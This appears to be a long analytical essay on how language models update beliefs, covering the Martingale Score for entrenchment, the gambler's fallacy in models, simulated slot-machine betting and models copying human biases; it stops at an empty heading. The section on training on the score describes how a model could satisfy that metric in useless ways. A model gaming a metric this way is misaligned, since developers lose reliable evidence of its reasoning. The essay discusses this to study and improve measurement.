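Even if ambiguous evidence can push rational people apart, political polarization may have mostly other causes. *When Beliefs Yield* reports evidence that people resist unwelcome arguments partly to protect their sense of who they are. Boston Review's *Polarization or Propaganda* contrasts explanations based on how groups reason with one based on propaganda. Polarization caused by propaganda is easier to explain as rational than polarization caused by a wish to protect one's identity. Someone who has good reasons to trust a dishonest source can be misled without reasoning badly, whereas a wish to protect one's identity would influence people even when their evidence was clear.

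People may also choose surroundings that suit opinions they already have. A commenter on Dorst's post suggested that liberals may be more likely to go to college. In a study that Dorst cites, 30% of students became more liberal at college and 17% became more conservative, so selection can't be the only explanation. But without a comparison with similar people who didn't go, the figures don't show how much of the change college caused. Dorst claims only that real polarization might be rational, and that it wouldn't look very different if it were.

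## The Martingale Score: testing whether models entrench their first opinion

The martingale property lets us test reasoning without knowing the right answers. A person whose beliefs keep moving in a predictable direction violates it, whatever the truth is. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to language models that reason in writing before they answer. The aim was to detect belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to move further toward the side one already favours, regardless of the evidence.

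For each step of a model's reasoning, they take its belief before the step, $b$, and the change in that belief, $\Delta b$. They then fit a straight line:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \varepsilon$$

The Martingale Score, $M$, is the estimated slope $\beta_1$, which equals the covariance of $\Delta b$ and $b$ divided by the variance of $b$. If the martingale property holds, the score should differ from zero only by chance. If the score is 0.1 and a model starts with a belief of 0.8 on one question and 0.3 on another, its belief on the first will move, on average, 0.05 further up than its belief on the second. The score describes a single step, so the effect compounds. Over ten steps, a score of 0.1 would widen a gap of 20 points to 52.

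### Reading beliefs from text

He et al. had a separate judge model, GPT-4o, read each piece of reasoning and give a probability after every step. They didn't ask the models for their own probabilities because models often report their confidence inaccurately.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick on three kinds of questions. The forecasting questions came from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket. Others came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite strangers to argue them out of an opinion. The third kind asked whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned alone, step by step (chain of thought), or debated a copy of themselves. They received no extra instruction, a prompt to think critically about their prior opinion, or a "prior-conforming"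 prompt to argue only for what they already believed.

Of the 54 chain-of-thought setups, 51 had positive scores. He and colleagues report averages of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. Their abstract lists forecasting among the domains more prone to entrenchment, but it has the lowest average of the three. The paper review average appears to ignore the signs of the scores. If the three negative scores are counted as negative, it is 0.057. The table averages the published scores over the six models, keeping the signs.

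| Domain | No extra prompt | Critical thinking | Prior-conforming | Debate, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 | −0.010 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 | 0.143 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 | 0.072 |

The first three columns are for chain of thought. In forecasting, the prompts had the expected effect, and none of the 18 debate scores was clearly different from zero. He et al. conclude from a regression on all their data that debate reduces entrenchment, although in paper review debate scored higher than chain of thought.

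All three negative scores came from models reviewing papers under the prior-conforming prompt, which was supposed to produce the most entrenchment. This may be because the judge, GPT-4o, was instructed to report its own belief as an "independent third-party observer". Its first probability is meant to be its belief before considering any of the reasoning, so it may reflect GPT-4o's opinion of the paper more than the reviewing model's. If GPT-4o leans toward acceptance and the reviewing model argues only for rejection, GPT-4o's belief will move toward rejection and the score will fall, however entrenched the reviewing model is.

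Other judges mostly agreed with GPT-4o. Three language models' ratings correlated with its ratings at 0.75 to 0.78, and two people's at 0.88 and 0.72, though each person rated 20 problems or fewer. This is good evidence that different readers respond to the text similarly, but weaker evidence about what the model that wrote it believed.

The judge also sees the whole chain of reasoning at once and rates all the beliefs together. It is supposed to base each rating on the current and earlier steps, but later steps could still influence it. Suppose beliefs vary across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each step moves them unpredictably with a standard deviation of 10. If the judge shifts every rating a fifth of the way toward the next one, a perfect Bayesian will score about 0.04, which is close to the average in forecasting. Showing the judge one step at a time would prevent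 this error.

### The link with accuracy

He and colleagues compared their score with the Brier score on the questions that had answers. In chain-of-thought forecasting, setups with a Martingale Score near zero had Brier scores slightly below 0.25, the score a model would get by answering 50% every time. At a Martingale Score of 0.04, the Brier score was worse than 0.25.

This is the best evidence that the Martingale Score detects something harmful, but it has limits. Each data point is one combination of model, prompt and method, so there are only 18 for chain-of-thought forecasting. In a third of them, the prompt told the model to ignore opposing arguments, which could lower accuracy and raise the score without either causing the other. He and colleagues controlled for the prompt in some of their regressions, but their claim to have demonstrated causality is too strong. They also used the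 absolute value of the score, which counts a model that abandons its opinions too readily as entrenched. For paper review, they report the link in their results but say in their limitations that the study doesn't demonstrate it.

### What a positive score shows

A model can get a high score simply by being cautious at first. Suppose its final beliefs are perfectly calibrated, but its first reports are only four-fifths as far from 50% as they should be:

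| Calibrated belief | First report | Final report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | +0.08 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 | +0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | −0.08 |

The change is always a quarter of the first report's distance from 0.5, so the score is +0.25. That is higher than all but one of the scores in the main study, although here the reasoning only corrects an overcautious first report.

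The martingale property does fail here, because the model could have predicted its own change of mind. It should have reported 0.90 instead of 0.82 from the beginning. But the error is in the first report, whereas "entrenchment" implies that it is in the reasoning that followed.

Now suppose the first reports were the calibrated ones, so claims the model initially put at 82% come true 82% of the time. The reports and the score stay the same, but now the reasoning has made the model overconfident. A researcher has to know how the questions turned out to tell the two cases apart.

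A calibrated belief of $p$ has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 0.25. Forecasting setups with Brier scores above 0.25 on a large set of questions probably didn't end with calibrated beliefs, so initial caution can't be the whole explanation for them.

It is less clear whether the reasoning caused the damage. He and colleagues found that, on average, reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth, except under the prior-conforming prompt. But they measured the absolute difference between belief and outcome, which overconfidence can reduce. If a model is 70% confident in claims that are true 70% of the time, and then becomes 90% confident, the average difference falls from 0.42 to 0.34 while its Brier score gets worse, from 0.21 to 0.25. Comparing Brier scores before and after the reasoning would be a better test.

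### Random error and new data

Random error in the first reports pushes the score down. If the judge happens to rate a belief too high, its next rating will probably be lower, and the model will seem to have changed its mind. When the true beliefs of a perfect Bayesian have variance $v$ and the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected score in a large sample is

$$M = -\frac{\sigma^2}{v + \sigma^2}$$

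With standard deviations of 20 points for the beliefs and 10 for the errors, this is −0.2. If the first reports also had a standard deviation of 20 points before the errors, errors of that size would exactly cancel a true score of +0.25. So a score of zero doesn't prove that a model is reasoning well. But random error can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, which would probably have been higher without it.

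Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, derived this bias and a correction for it. (Claude Opus 4.8 had noticed the problem while looking for bugs, though its own solution was incomplete.) They replace the belief just before the change with the one from a step earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the change:

$$\tilde{M} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta b_t,\, b_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Cov}(b_t,\, b_{t-1})}$$

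A simulated Bayesian whose beliefs were observed with error scored −0.035 on the original measure and +0.002 on the corrected one.

Akke and colleagues then tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on problems in chemistry and biology. One such problem was to find the combination of solvent, base and temperature that gives the best reaction. The models chose a batch of experiments, received the results and chose again. A judge used each model's reasoning to estimate the probability the model gave to each ingredient being in the best combination.

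The corrected scores were negative at every step, meaning the models overreacted to new results. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones. Beliefs that Akke and colleagues inferred from the choice of experiments showed a similar pattern. The correction assumes that errors in successive ratings are unrelated. Errors that faded gradually would still make the corrected score negative, so some of the apparent overreaction could come from the judge.

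These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because He and colleagues studied models that kept reasoning without new data. Perhaps models become more entrenched in an opinion when they reason on their own, but give it up too quickly when new data arrives. A developer who responded to the entrenchment by training a model to hold its opinions more loosely could make it overreact even more to new data.

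### Whose average should stay the same?

The martingale property in Dorst's argument requires that a reasoner's expected later credence, calculated from her own current probabilities, equal her present credence. The Martingale Score instead averages over real questions, and that average can differ from the reasoner's own expectation even when she updates perfectly.

Suppose a forecaster is 70% confident in each of 100 claims and 30% confident in each of 100 others, and will learn tomorrow which are true. In the first set, she expects 70 of her credences to rise to 100% and 30 to fall to zero, which would leave the average at 70%. She likewise expects the average in the second set to stay at 30%, so she satisfies the martingale property. But 90 claims in the first set and 10 in the second turn out to be true, so her averages move to 90% and 10%. Her Martingale Score is +1, although she did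 nothing except believe the answers when she saw them. If she had been overconfident instead, with 60 claims true in the first set and 40 in the second, her score would have been −0.5.

An economics paper, *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), states the assumption that rules out such cases. It uses a related test, which compares the movement in people's beliefs with the fall in their uncertainty. These should be equal on average for a Bayesian if her beliefs match the true probabilities given her evidence. A Martingale Score therefore tests a model's starting beliefs and its updating together.

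The average over real questions is more useful to a developer, for the same reason that calibration training is worthwhile even when a model's errors were rational. But to raise a first report from 82% to 90%, the developer has to know how often such claims come true.

### Could ambiguity excuse a model?

Dorst argues that rational people can violate the martingale property when they can't be sure what their evidence supports. The same might be true of models. When they reasoned alone, their scores were higher on contested opinions and paper reviews, where it is hard to say how much an argument should count, than on forecasts. Ambiguous evidence could explain the difference, but so could a tendency to entrench opinions most when nothing can prove them wrong.

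Dorst's main example wouldn't produce a Martingale Score. Haley begins every word puzzle at 50%, so her starting beliefs have no variance and the slope is undefined, even though her average credence rises by eight points. For the score to be positive, beliefs that start higher have to rise more, or fall less, than beliefs that start lower. Selective scrutiny could have this effect, for instance if a model that leans toward rejecting a paper looks harder for flaws in the favourable reviews.

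Even then, Dorst excuses a predictable change only if the reasoner can expect it to make her beliefs more accurate on the question she cares about. That excuse seems weak in forecasting, where the setups with higher scores were less accurate and some did worse than always answering 50%. ChangeMyView had the highest average score, but it has no answer key, so we can't tell whether the excuse holds there.

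One way to separate ambiguity from entrenchment is to give models evidence whose effect is clear. *DERELAB* (2026) does this with logic puzzles about rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly, but penguins don't". It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and puzzle type, and one of the two exceptions was an artefact of question order. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for this bias because the rules determine what each new fact implies. But the bias was stronger for most models on puzzles with conflicting sources and distracting details, and weaker in a model that used extended thinking, so some of it may come from losing track of a complicated problem.

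Researchers could also toss a coin to choose the model's first opinion. They would tell the model to begin by defending yes or no, explain that the choice was random, and then give it the same evidence either way. The evidence would be equally ambiguous in both cases, so if the final beliefs still depended on the coin, the model would be holding on to an opinion it had no reason to adopt.

Entrenchment might also show up as a quick recovery from doubt. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) examined 117 cases in which one of four models lost at least 10 points of confidence during its reasoning. If entrenchment were overriding justified doubts, confidence should have recovered more after a drop caused by a real error than after a drop in error-free reasoning. Instead, the share of lost confidence regained at the next step was about 7 percentage points lower after a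 real error, with a 95% interval from 26 points lower to 12 points higher. The study found no sign of this kind of entrenchment, but its sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

Ambiguity also excuses a model's drift less than a person's, because a developer with a thousand marked questions can estimate the drift and correct it, as Haley could have corrected hers.

### Training on the score

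He and colleagues suggest using the score as a training objective, partly to test it further. If training reduced both the Martingale Score and the Brier score, that would be new evidence that the Martingale Score tracks good reasoning.

If this were the only training objective, a model could easily satisfy it in useless ways. A model that never changed its first belief would have a $\Delta b$ of zero on every question and so score exactly zero, even though it was completely entrenched. If training penalized only positive scores, a model could also do well by adding random error to its early reports.

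*Martingale-Consistent Self-Supervised Learning* (Gögl, Xing and Yau, 2026) addresses a similar problem in models that predict from incomplete data. For example, a model might estimate a patient's risk of sepsis at 30% from vital signs, even though its estimates after laboratory tests will average 45%. The paper's training method penalizes that gap. A model that gives every patient the same risk also has no gap, so the method combines the penalty with an ordinary reward for accurate prediction. This improved calibration when some data were missing, though none of the experiments used language models.

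No published study seems to have trained a language model on the Martingale Score itself. The nearest attempt is *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which two small models repeatedly answered the same multiple-choice question while seeing their previous answers. A model's own answers contain no new information about the world, so its probabilities shouldn't drift, but they did, mostly over the first five answers. Kim and colleagues then trained the models to make their early probabilities match their later ones.

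The drift fell sharply and accuracy stayed about the same, but calibration improved only in some conditions. On one set of science questions, Llama 3.1 8B had a calibration error of 12.5 points when asked directly. After training, the error was 8.5 points if the prompt included five sample answers from the model and 19.4 if it included one. Kim and colleagues warn that their method stabilizes incorrect beliefs as well as correct ones.

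*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a LessWrong post from a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives another reason for doubt. The project used the Martingale Score alongside measures of other failings, such as sycophancy and inconsistency. Training a model on one measure rarely improved its results on another, and about half the time it did nothing or made them worse. None of these setups made forecasts more accurate, though the post gives no separate result for training on the Martingale Score. Training directly on the Brier score did improve forecasting, both in calibration and in telling likely events from unlikely ones.

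When the right answers are available, developers can also target entrenchment more directly. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures whether a model tests its guesses with cases that could prove them wrong. It reports that fine-tuning made models less biased in this respect, more successful at the task, and better at correcting their mistakes in mathematics. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) plants a suggested answer in the question and rewards the model for being right. The model gets a bonus for answering correctly when the suggestion is wrong and a penalty for following a wrong suggestion. It gets no bonus for agreeing with a correct suggestion, since that could teach it to follow every suggestion.

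A developer who has the correct answers could also apply the Brier score to the model's first and last beliefs. If each is the best estimate the model can make at that point, its beliefs won't drift predictably. The Martingale Score would be most useful on questions where no correct answer is available, such as those on ChangeMyView, but there a developer can't tell which belief is at fault. A model could lower its score by becoming more open to objections, or by stating its eventual conclusion just as confidently before it has considered any.

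## The gambler's fallacy: does a justification for people extend to models that copy them?

A language model can learn a way of reasoning from people without having had the experiences that made it reasonable for them. The gambler's fallacy is a useful case because Dorst has defended it in people in some detail, and researchers have found versions of it in models.

People commit the gambler's fallacy when they expect a random process to switch more often than it does. After a coin lands tails four times in a row, someone may feel that heads is "due", although tails is still just as likely. The opposite error, the hot-hand fallacy, is to expect the streak to continue. *CogBias* (2026), a study of biases in language models, cites evidence of the gambler's fallacy from casinos and judges' decisions. When researchers ask people to make up a sequence of fair coin tosses, the sequence switches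 between heads and tails about 60% of the time.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the gambler's fallacy to a belief in a "law of small numbers". Half of all coin tosses land heads in the long run, so people expect a short series to balance out too. In *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, Dorst (2024) argues that we should expect the same pattern from people who follow Bayes' rule but don't know how the outcomes are generated.

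### How a Bayesian comes to expect a switch

Dorst imagines Baylee, an office worker who bets on whether a Prius or a Jeep will get the best parking spot each morning. She knows that each gets it about half the time. In fact the results are independent, so yesterday's winner always has a 50% chance of winning today (Dorst calls this hypothesis Steady). But Baylee doesn't know this. The loser might leave home earlier the next day, which would make a switch more likely (Switchy), or get discouraged and try less hard, which would make a repeat more likely (Sticky).

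In his main model, Switchy gives a 58% chance of a switch after one win, 66% after two in a row and 74% after three, rising to 90% after five or more. Sticky gives the same chances to the streak continuing. If $c$ is the distance of these chances from 50%, Baylee's credence that a streak will continue is

$$P(\text{continue}) = 0.5 + c\,\big[P(\text{Sticky}) - P(\text{Switchy})\big]$$

After three wins, $c$ is 0.24. If she is 40% confident in Switchy, 40% in Steady and 20% in Sticky, she is 45% confident that the streak will continue. She expects a switch whenever she finds Switchy more plausible than Sticky. But she began equally confident in all three hypotheses, and both Switchy and Sticky are false, so it isn't obvious why she would favour either.

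A calculation for the first three days shows how it happens. The table covers the cases where the Prius wins first, and the other cases are symmetrical.

| First three winners | Chance if Switchy | Chance if Steady | Chance if Sticky | Confidence in Switchy afterwards | Confidence in Sticky afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prius, Jeep, Prius | 34% | 25% | 18% | 44% | 23% |
| Prius, Jeep, Jeep | 24% | 25% | 24% | 33% | 33% |
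| Prius, Prius, Jeep | 28% | 25% | 20% | 38% | 27% |
| Prius, Prius, Prius | 14% | 25% | 38% | 18% | 49% |

Because the process is really Steady, all four patterns are equally common. Two of them favour Switchy over Sticky and only one favours Sticky over Switchy, so if many Bayesians each watched a different three days, twice as many would lean toward Switchy as toward Sticky. Their average confidence would also be higher in Switchy, but only slightly at this stage (33.5% to 33.2%). In Dorst's simulations, the ratio between the two averages keeps growing as people see more results.

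Dorst explains the asymmetry by how each process affects its own streaks. Switchy tends to end its streaks, which brings its chances back near 50%, where it looks much like Steady. Sticky prolongs its streaks, so it spends more time far from 50%.

Dorst adds that results from a Steady process provide, on average, more evidence against Sticky than against Switchy. On the measure he uses, KL divergence, this is wrong for someone who remembers every result. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much better the true hypothesis predicts the data than its rival does. Sticky assigns a continuation the same probability that Switchy assigns a switch, and a Steady process produces both equally often, so the two averages are equal. The evidence is spread unevenly, however, because many people see mild evidence for Switchy while a few see a long streak that strongly favours Sticky. Dorst's simulations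 still support his conclusion that most Bayesians, and the average one, will expect a switch.

### What limited memory adds

The effect soon fades for someone with a perfect memory. After 150 results, the average Bayesian is about 95% confident in Steady and gives a three-day streak a 49% chance of continuing. But people don't remember every coin toss they have seen. Dorst supposes they remember rough totals, such as how many tosses landed heads in each part of a long series.

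Rough totals favour Switchy more strongly than full records do. Over 1,000 mornings, the number of Prius wins has a standard deviation of about 16 if the process is Steady, 11 if it is Switchy and 51 if it is Sticky. If Baylee started out equally confident in all three and remembers only that the Prius won 510 times, she should now be 46% confident in Switchy, 39% in Steady and 15% in Sticky. A total so close to half is unlikely if the process is Sticky, but it fits the other two about equally well.

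In one simulation, Dorst gave some of his Bayesians 50 results to learn from. Others had a rough memory of 1,000 results, which held only the number of wins in each of seven parts. He then showed them a new streak and asked how likely it was to continue.

| Length of streak | After 50 results | With a rough memory of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.8% | 47.5% |
| 3 | 47.7% | 44.5% |
| 8 | 61.8% | 57.1% |

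The reversal happens because the streak is evidence for Sticky over Switchy. After three wins, the Bayesians still lean toward Switchy, under which a switch is now quite likely. After eight, they are on average more confident in Sticky than in Switchy. Real people also expect a switch after short streaks and a continuation after long ones, a pattern that few other theories predict.

The match with people is less impressive because it depends on the simulation's settings. When people make up coin tosses, they continue a streak 41.5% of the time. Dorst's simulated Bayesians do so 40.6% of the time if they remember ten totals and choose each toss by a majority of 20 imagined ones, but 48.4% of the time if they have seen 50 results and imagine only one. Dorst varies the number of remembered totals from four to 20 across comparisons and leaves formal model-fitting to future work. The simulations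 therefore show that a Bayesian could behave as people do, but they don't establish that people are Bayesians.

There are also simpler explanations. Hahn and Warren, whose theory Dorst discusses, point out that among the 16 possible series of four tosses, "heads, heads, tails" appears in four and "heads, heads, heads" in only three, because the series of four heads contains "heads, heads, heads" twice. Someone who notices whether a pattern appears, but not how often, will think streaks are rarer than they are. Dorst objects that this doesn't explain why people would ignore how often a pattern appears, or why their expectations reverse after long streaks.

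### When the defence lapses

If Baylee becomes certain that the process is Steady, the formula gives a 50% chance of a switch after any streak. Dorst accepts this, and says that anyone who knows the results are independent knows that a switch is no more likely than usual, so a person who expects one either lacks that knowledge or isn't using it.

But he doubts that many people should be certain. The odds on slot machines can change, some roulette wheels have had slight biases, and a tossed coin has about a 51% chance of landing the way it started. The coin is a poor example for his purpose, because a person who picks it up as it landed and tosses it again should expect a repeat, if anything. A switch would be more likely only if she turned the coin over before each toss, and even then its chance would be only about 51%.

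An experimenter who wants to rule out Dorst's defence should say that each toss is independent of the others, because a coin described only as "fair" could still be a Switchy coin that lands heads half the time. Once people have been told this, a small remaining doubt can justify only a small error. Someone who is 95% confident in Steady and puts the other 5% on Switchy should never give a streak less than a 48% chance of continuing. Forgetting old tosses can't justify a lower figure either, because this person has been told that the tosses are independent and no longer has to infer it from past results.

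### What experiments find in models

In 2023 Dorst asked GPT-4 to generate five series of 100 fair coin tosses, and reported the results in a blog post, *ChatGPT challenges the case for human irrationality*. The series switched between heads and tails 60.8% of the time, almost exactly the human rate. GPT-4 switched 52% of the time after a single result, 72% after a streak of two and 79% after a streak of three. It switched after every streak of four, though there were only nine of those.

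Models may do better when asked for a probability. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 classic questions to 12 older models, 100 times each. Ten of the questions concerned beliefs, including the gambler's fallacy. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. A model could therefore pass a test that asks about the next toss and still produce coin tosses that switch between heads and tails too often.

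The tendency to switch too often may come from the later stages of training. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Llama 3.1 models trained only to predict text with versions trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. They asked for ten random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The text-predicting models most often repeated a number three times, as a random process does. All the further-trained versions most often gave ten different numbers, which would happen by chance about once in 650 attempts.

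If the fallacy came simply from predicting what people write, the text-predicting models should have shown it too. The other models may have learned it from examples of good answers, or from raters who preferred lists that looked random. West and Potts don't test either explanation. Some users may want the pattern, since a person who asks for ten raffle numbers probably doesn't want repeats.

It does harm in other settings. West and Potts also had the models play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that could see the probability of each move. Meta's instruction-trained version of the larger Llama model won 17% of rounds and lost 67%, while the version trained only to predict text won 34% and lost 49%.

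### A slot machine that always pays badly

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a game where streaks might influence their betting. Six models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, started with $100 on a simulated slot machine. It paid three times the bet with a probability of 30%, so each dollar bet lost ten cents on average and the best policy was to stop immediately. In some games every bet was $10, while in others the model could bet any amount from $5 to $100, up to its balance. Each model played 1,600 games of each kind, under 32 prompts.

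With fixed bets, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1% of games. When the models chose their bets, the rate ranged from 5.4% for Gemma 2 9B to 72.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. In a separate test of three models, Lee and colleagues compared a fixed bet with a free choice of any bet up to the same amount. Free choice still led to more bankruptcies, so the wider range of bets doesn't explain all of the difference.

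The gambler's fallacy could make such bets look attractive. A bet on this machine breaks even when the chance of winning is one in three. A model that treated a win as slightly overdue, and so raised its estimate from 30% to 34%, would calculate an expected profit.

But the evidence fits chasing losses better than a belief that a win is due. In the test with equal maximum bets, the models placed a bet in at least 96% of the games with free choice, even though the prompts stated the payout and the win rate. They placed the first bet before there was any streak to reason about. Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose one bet at the start and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again each round.

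The share of its balance that a model bet rose by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. Lee and colleagues counted every fall as zero in these averages, which makes random variation look like escalation. If a model chose at random each time between betting 10% and 20% of its balance, its average "rise" would be 25%. The larger figure after losses is harder to dismiss, although part of it arises because a loss shrinks the balance.

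The models' explanations are also mixed. Lee and colleagues searched them for phrases such as "overdue" and "due for", using rules that no human reader had validated. Some models talked more about changed odds when they could choose their bets than when bets were fixed, and others talked less. After three losses in a row, Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested "a potential cold streak", although it had been told that the win rate was 30%. That is closer to the hot-hand fallacy than to the gambler's fallacy. Half of the prompts also included a hint that a hidden pattern might exist, so it was reasonable for models given those prompts to look for patterns, even though continuing to bet was a poor response.

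None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026, so they don't measure how common the fallacy is now. But they show that a developer has to test a model's predictions, the sequences it makes up and its bets separately.

### Is a human-like error a sign of good reasoning?

In his post, Dorst draws two conclusions from GPT-4's errors. The cautious one is that a system can work by probabilities and still commit the gambler's fallacy, so the fallacy doesn't show that human minds work in some other way. The radical one is that such errors may be signs of rationality. He makes the same argument about the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone.

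The standard example describes Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. In one experiment, 85% of people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-4 recognized the puzzle in its usual wording and answered correctly, but it made the error when Dorst changed the puzzle slightly.

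Dorst and Mandelkern's theory of guessing gives people an excuse for choosing "feminist bank teller" over "bank teller". Suppose Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and a 4% chance of being a feminist bank teller. Of the four combinations of the two traits, "bank teller" rules out two and "feminist bank teller" rules out three. "Feminist bank teller" is then the better guess if $J$, the value placed on being informative, is above about 2.4. That is less than the 2.8 needed to make "Yale or Harvard" the best guess in the law-school example. But people were asked which statement was more probable, and "feminist bank teller" is still the wrong answer to that question.

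*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) notes that no Bayesian model can reproduce the conjunction fallacy. This is compatible with Dorst's cautious conclusion, because the same paper shows that an ordinary probabilistic system can reproduce the fallacy if answering one question changes how the system answers the next. GPT-4's probabilities also apply to words, so it can have a 90% probability of writing the wrong answer without breaking any law of probability.

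This supports the cautious conclusion but undermines the radical one. A system that chooses words by probability can produce any sentence, sensible or not, so we can learn very little from its errors about whether the same errors are rational in people.

An obvious objection to the radical conclusion is that GPT-4 learned the errors from people. Dorst replies that a copy of human text would be about as clever as the average internet user, whereas GPT-4 does far better on hard exams. He asks why, if it can pick out the right answers to a law-school test from its training data, it can't also pick out the right answer to the Linda problem.

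Commenters on the post answered that a language model predicts what a particular writer would say in a particular context, so it should give an expert's answer to a prompt that resembles an exam but may give an ordinary person's answer to a casual question. This fits the Linda result well, because the usual wording appears in many texts alongside the correct answer, and GPT-4 did worse once the wording changed.

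A better test changes the puzzle so that the familiar answer is wrong. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), for example, tells models that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist. The correct answer is now "feminist", so a model that has only memorized "bank teller" will get it wrong.

### Copying a bias from the page

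Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) argue in *Mimicry Without Understanding* that models imitate what people do even when it makes no sense, and even when the text calls it a bias. They ran four studies on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, with 100 separate runs of each model in each condition. None of the studies was about the gambler's fallacy, but they are the most direct attempt to see how a model adopts a human bias.

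The first two studies used two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In the first study, the prompt gave examples of people's preferences, such as 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a certain amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of one or the other. When the certain amount was also 10, so that copying people's preference lost no money, the models took it only if it was in the currency people preferred in 37.5% of runs. When it was 5, half of what the lottery paid, they still did so in 17% of runs.

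In the second study, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which shows only that they preferred more money, yet the models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. Yechiam and Tarabeih call it illogical to infer from these choices that people liked Tenits. But the prompt introduced the choices with the statement that people "tend to treat them differently". A reader who took the choices as examples of that statement would also conclude that people liked Tenits.

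The other two studies concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. A loss-aversion coefficient of 2 means that losing $1 matters as much as gaining $2. The models first read about an invented experiment in which most people had been either averse to losses or keen on gains. They then accepted or rejected coin-toss bets that won $6 or lost between $2 and $7.

After reading about loss-averse people, GPT-4o had an average coefficient of about 1.24, against 1.07 after reading about people who liked to gamble. Qwen's were 1.74 and about 0.93. Whether the invented experiment had 10,583 participants or 43 made almost no difference. This is the best evidence in the paper for shallow copying, because a model using the experiment to learn what is sensible should give less weight to a small sample.

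In the last study, the models read summaries of real papers on loss aversion. One paper reported a coefficient of 1.96 and described the tendency as disproportionate, while another reported 1.07. GPT-4o's coefficient was 1.79 after the first summary and 1.04 after the second, compared with 1.09 when it read nothing. Qwen's coefficient changed much less, from 1.17 to 1.05. When GPT-4o read the full papers, its coefficients were 1.52 and 1.08.

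Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about bias could become self-fulfilling prophecies. But they told the models that read a paper to answer using "only" the information in it. A paper on how people treat losses contains little else to base a choice on, so models that chose as those people would may just have been following instructions. The experiment also put the paper in the prompt, so it doesn't show that training on thousands of such papers has the same effect.

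Lee and colleagues found much less imitation. They showed models an example game in which the player kept raising the bets, and bankruptcies increased in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule. One player's game may influence a model less than a report of what most people do. Neither study traces a bias to the training data, so copying is a plausible but unproven explanation of the gambler's fallacy in models.

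### Does the excuse carry over?

Dorst's defence depends on what a person has seen and what she has forgotten. If a model is told in the prompt that the tosses are independent, uncertainty about the process can't justify its error. Limited memory can't justify it either if the prompt includes all the earlier results.

For a process the model knows nothing about, the defence supports the opposite prediction, that a streak will continue. In the table of Baylee's first three mornings, three wins for the Prius left her 49% confident in Sticky and 18% in Switchy, so she should give the Prius a 57% chance of winning again. Dorst's Bayesians expect a switch after three wins only because they have already watched the process for a while. A model that predicts a switch in a completely new process has copied their conclusion without having the evidence that justified it.

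Even if a model can reasonably trust people who did watch, as the student Georgie reasonably trusted her textbook, the average of many reasonable opinions can be a much worse guide than their combined evidence. Suppose 100 of Dorst's Bayesians each see a different 50 results. On average, they give a streak of three a 47.7% chance of continuing. Together they have seen 5,000 results, enough to make anyone with the full list almost certain that the process was Steady. A model trained to match their average answer would learn the 47.7% figure without the information that could have corrected it.

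The developer should therefore train the error away wherever the prompt establishes that results are independent. The model should not be trained to answer 50% every time, because earlier results can change the odds. After three red cards from a full, shuffled deck, the chance that the next card is black is 26 in 49, or 53%, and a basketball player who has just scored may really be more likely to score again.

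A good test would describe the same streak several times and change only the information about the process. In one version the results are independent, in another they come from a deck of cards, and in a third the description includes a long record full of streaks. In a study that Dorst cites, people adjusted to such records, giving the current streak a 61% chance of continuing when the earlier results had rarely switched and 43% when they had switched often. If a model predicts a switch in every version, the developer has good reason to think it learned the habit without the reasoning that can justify it.

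## Causal judgments: people allow for unmentioned causes and models often do not

When people reason about simple causes and effects, their answers tend to depart from probability theory in two ways. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 models 11 questions that 48 students had answered in an earlier experiment, and most of the models avoided both errors. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models reason better than the students, because the questions leave out the figures needed to work out a right answer, and at least one of the students' errors could come from a sensible assumption about what is missing.

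### Two causes and one effect

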